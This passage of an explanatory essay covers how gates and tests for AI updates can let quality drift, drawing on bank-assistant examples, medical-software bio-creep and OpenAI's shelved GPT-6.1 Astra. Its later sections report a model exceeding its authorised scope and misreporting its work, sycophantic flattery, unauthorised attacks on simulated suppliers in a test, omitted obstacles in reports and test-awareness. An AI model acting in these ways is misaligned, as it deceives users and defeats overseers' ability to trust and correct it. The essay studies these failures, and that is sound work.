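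An operator who checked only the latest cases and the unseen ones would have missed this decline, because one score fell slightly and the other rose. The gate did not prevent the decline, because it no longer tested the old cases. An organisation that wants to preserve its earlier corrections therefore has to keep testing them.

The memory's effect on unseen cases is less certain. The copy with the memory scored 3.3 points higher after four rounds, but the difference is not statistically significant (the 95% confidence interval runs from 4 points lower to 10 points higher). The experiment also can't show how much of the benefit on old cases came from testing them and how much from showing them to the model that rewrote the procedures.

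### How small losses add up

A gate with a tolerance can let a system decline a long way if it compares each version only with the one before. Suppose the bank allows each update to lose up to 5% of the previous version's pass rate. The lowest level it permits after n updates is 0.95ⁿ of the starting level. If it compares every version with the January one instead, the limit never moves:

| Updates | Lowest level permitted, compared with the previous version | Lowest level permitted, compared with the January version |
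|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 95% |

The bank's assistant stated the card fee in 95 of 100 answers in January. After ten updates, the first rule would let that number fall to 57, while the second would stop it at about 90. At Cursor's fastest pace of a release every five hours, ten updates would take about two days.

These are worst cases, and random losses would rarely use up the whole allowance at every update. But if customers' ratings consistently favour vague answers, each update is likely to shift the system further towards them.

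A fixed comparison also makes a slow decline easier to detect. If the assistant loses three points a month and the bank tests it on 100 questions, each month's loss could easily be chance. By June its score is 15 points below January's, which is very unlikely to be chance.

ESCROW compares every candidate in a run with the version from the start of that run. Shu and colleagues chose this because a floor that moved with each accepted candidate could keep falling. However, the next run starts from the new version and sets new floors, so a category could still lose up to 5% per run. The average did not fall this way in the four-round experiment.

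### Lessons from medical software

Medical researchers call this kind of decline "bio-creep". It can happen when each new drug only has to be about as good as the last one approved, so each can be slightly worse than the one before and still pass. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same problem for diagnostic software.

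In their first simulation, the manufacturer kept proposing versions that were 2.5 percentage points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on another, and alternated between the two measures. Each version looked acceptable next to the last, but together they made the software worse on both. In the second, the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternately declined and improved. The table gives the final sensitivity, the share of ill patients that the software correctly identified:

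| Rule for approving an update | Steady decline | Rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Compare it with the latest approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| Compare it with the first version | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Compare it with every approved version | 0.778 | 0.799 |
| Never update | 0.788 | 0.697 |

Comparing each update with a fixed baseline prevented the steady decline but let the software lose improvements made since the first version. Comparing each update with every approved version protected against both, as long as conditions stayed the same. BMO's memory of solved cases similarly protects improvements made after launch.

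The stricter rule delayed approval when the manufacturer proposed large improvements in quick succession, and average sensitivity over the simulation was 0.753, compared with 0.771 when updates only had to match the latest version. Feng and colleagues also found that automatic rules can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

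Changing conditions are harder to handle. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the earlier method's guarantees hold only if the data don't shift over time. When Feng and colleagues simulated conditions in which the better version kept changing, their strict rule gave worse results on average than never updating.

The bank would face this problem if it cut its card fee, because an updated assistant could then match the January one and still state the old fee. The bank should set a fixed standard, such as stating the current fee in at least 95 of 100 answers, and update the answer key when the fee changes.

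### Faults that no test covers

Tests before an update can only catch the faults they measure. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it approved the flattering GPT-4o update, and has since acknowledged that its tests will sometimes lag behind what it learns from real use.

Turning complaints into tests, as BMO does, helps with faults that people notice. It won't catch the bank's missing charge for cash withdrawals abroad if no customers or staff complain about it. Someone would have to write that test from the fee policy. ESCROW does generate some cases directly from policy documents, but running the tests costs 10 to 100 times as much as the rest of the update process, which limits BMO to a few hundred cases at a time.

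A gate can also let through a fault that it has detected. Suppose a category has 105 test cases and the current version passes 90. With a 5% tolerance, a new version needs to pass only 86. If a bad edit breaks 10% of the cases that depend on one procedure, and the gate samples 20 of the cases that depend on it, there is an 88% chance that the sample includes at least one broken case. But it will include only two on average, which is too few to block the release unless other cases also fail.

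Slow harm is hard to test for because it can happen without any single answer being wrong. A customer who asks the assistant before every purchase may gradually stop checking her own balance. A test that scores one answer at a time would pass every answer she received.

### When the tests contain the bias

Tests built from biased feedback can entrench the bias. Suppose a bank's loan officers have approved 100 applicants whom the system had recommended rejecting, and 20 of these were acquaintances who did not qualify under the bank's policy. The bank turns all 100 overrides into test cases with "approve" as the correct answer, and it requires each update to pass at least 95 of them. The current system passes all 100. An improved version that rejects the 20 acquaintances passes only 80, so the bank does not release it. Keeping the old overrides as test cases therefore prolongs the bias.

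BMO is most exposed to this in its unusual cases. The written policy doesn't explicitly cover them, so the expected answer depends more on the reviewer's judgement. ESCROW's voting step removes changes that few copies of the model propose, but it would probably keep a change that many reviewers' notes support, even if the reviewers shared a bias. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on feedback quality and recommend regular audits for demographic bias.

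A correct test can also become wrong. If the bank turned July's card fee waiver for premium customers into a test case, that test would reject correct answers in October. The bank would need to give such tests an expiry date, as it would for a stored rule.

Independent tests are the obvious remedy. The bank could have compliance officers write test cases from the fee policy without seeing customers' ratings, and could judge loan decisions by repayments instead of loan officers' approval. The bank would then have to do much of the work it had hoped users' feedback would do.

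### Outcomes that arrive after release

Some of the best evidence about an update only becomes available after the organisation has to decide whether to release it. For example, the bank could count how many customers complain about an unexpected charge within 60 days of asking about fees. But a company that released a version every five hours would have released 288 versions in that time, and would struggle to tell which one was responsible for a rise in complaints. Such measures are therefore better for detecting a decline than for approving individual updates.

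The wait for outcomes can be much longer in medicine. Feng and colleagues describe a blood test for cancer whose developer checks its predictions against diagnoses over the next 30 months. The true outcome may never be measurable, because a positive result changes what patients and doctors do next.

A rise in complaints might also have nothing to do with the assistant. In summer, for example, more customers travel and pay card fees abroad. To check whether the updates caused the rise, the bank could keep a random group of customers, called a hold-out group, on an old version and compare their complaints with everyone else's.

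Suppose 10,000 customers ask about card fees in June, and 500 of them still have the January version of the assistant. Of those 500, 10 (2%) later complain about an unexpected charge, compared with 380 (4%) of the other 9,500. If the updates had made no difference, a group of 500 would have 10 or fewer complaints only about 1% of the time. A hold-out group of 50 would be too small, because it would have at most one complaint about 40% of the time even if both versions were equally bad.

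This differs from an ordinary A/B test, which usually compares a new version with the current one for a short time. A series of such tests can let through many small losses, as can a gate that compares each version with the last. OpenAI's account of how it reviewed GPT-4o updates describes small A/B tests but no group that stayed on an old version.

Hold-out groups have several weaknesses:

- The bank would be withholding improvements from some customers, and would have to correct dangerous errors and outdated fees in the old version too.
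- If the updated assistant influences call-centre staff, their answers will affect customers in both groups, and the comparison will understate the change.
- A bias that was already there in January, such as the missing cash charge, affects both groups equally and doesn't show up in the comparison.
- If the bank compares thumbs-up ratings instead of later complaints, the vaguer version may look like an improvement.

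### What a rollback can undo

When an update turns out to be harmful, the organisation can restore an earlier version. This works best for sudden faults. For example, OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's flattery within days and knew which update had introduced it.

If the bank's assistant has become vaguer over five monthly updates, no single update is clearly the cause. Restoring the January version would bring back the exact fee but lose five months of good corrections. BMO records every change to its procedures as readable text, so staff can look for the harmful edit and reverse it without losing the rest. They would still need to check whether later edits depended on it.

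Restoring an old model also leaves users' ratings of the bad version in the organisation's records. The bank would have to keep these out of later training, as it would answers written under a withdrawn rule, or the next version might reproduce the fault. A rollback can't undo what customers have learnt or come to expect, as OpenAI found when users wanted GPT-4o's warmth back.

### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

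After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when users liked the new version. It has since added checks at earlier stages. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, OpenAI describes a test of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend) that a model must pass before employees can use it.

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to introduce in ChatGPT and Codex in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised task and on how it reported its work to users. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than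 the previous version on two safety tests.

GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in another respect. Jain said it was less "lazy" than earlier models, meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult, and that this trades off against staying within scope. A single average might have hidden the decline, as it did for the four candidates that BMO's gate rejected. OpenAI judged the faults separately and blocked the release. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company planned to look for their cause and to train later versions from the same base model with rewards for correct behaviour.

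This shows that a company can stop an update it has already scheduled, even under commercial pressure. It is weaker evidence about drift caused by users, because none of these reports attributes the model's faults to user feedback. OpenAI's other recent delays are also weaker evidence about such drift. In its account of preparing Astra, OpenAI says it paused some training for two weeks, and held back some larger runs for longer, after a security incident involving the company Hugging Face.

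Models that pass tests before an update can still have serious faults. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on simulated software suppliers. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, so if it had compared later versions only with that model, it could have accepted the same fault again without recording any decline.

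In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of a similar fault. It evidently tolerated some decline on this measure in GPT-6.2 Astra, although the decline may have been smaller than in GPT-6.1 Astra.

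GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that tests are becoming more misleading, so a model that only matches its predecessor's scores may be less safe. Testing before each update is of little use against a model that behaves well only during tests. BMO builds its tests from real work, which might make them harder to recognise, but Shu and colleagues did not examine this.
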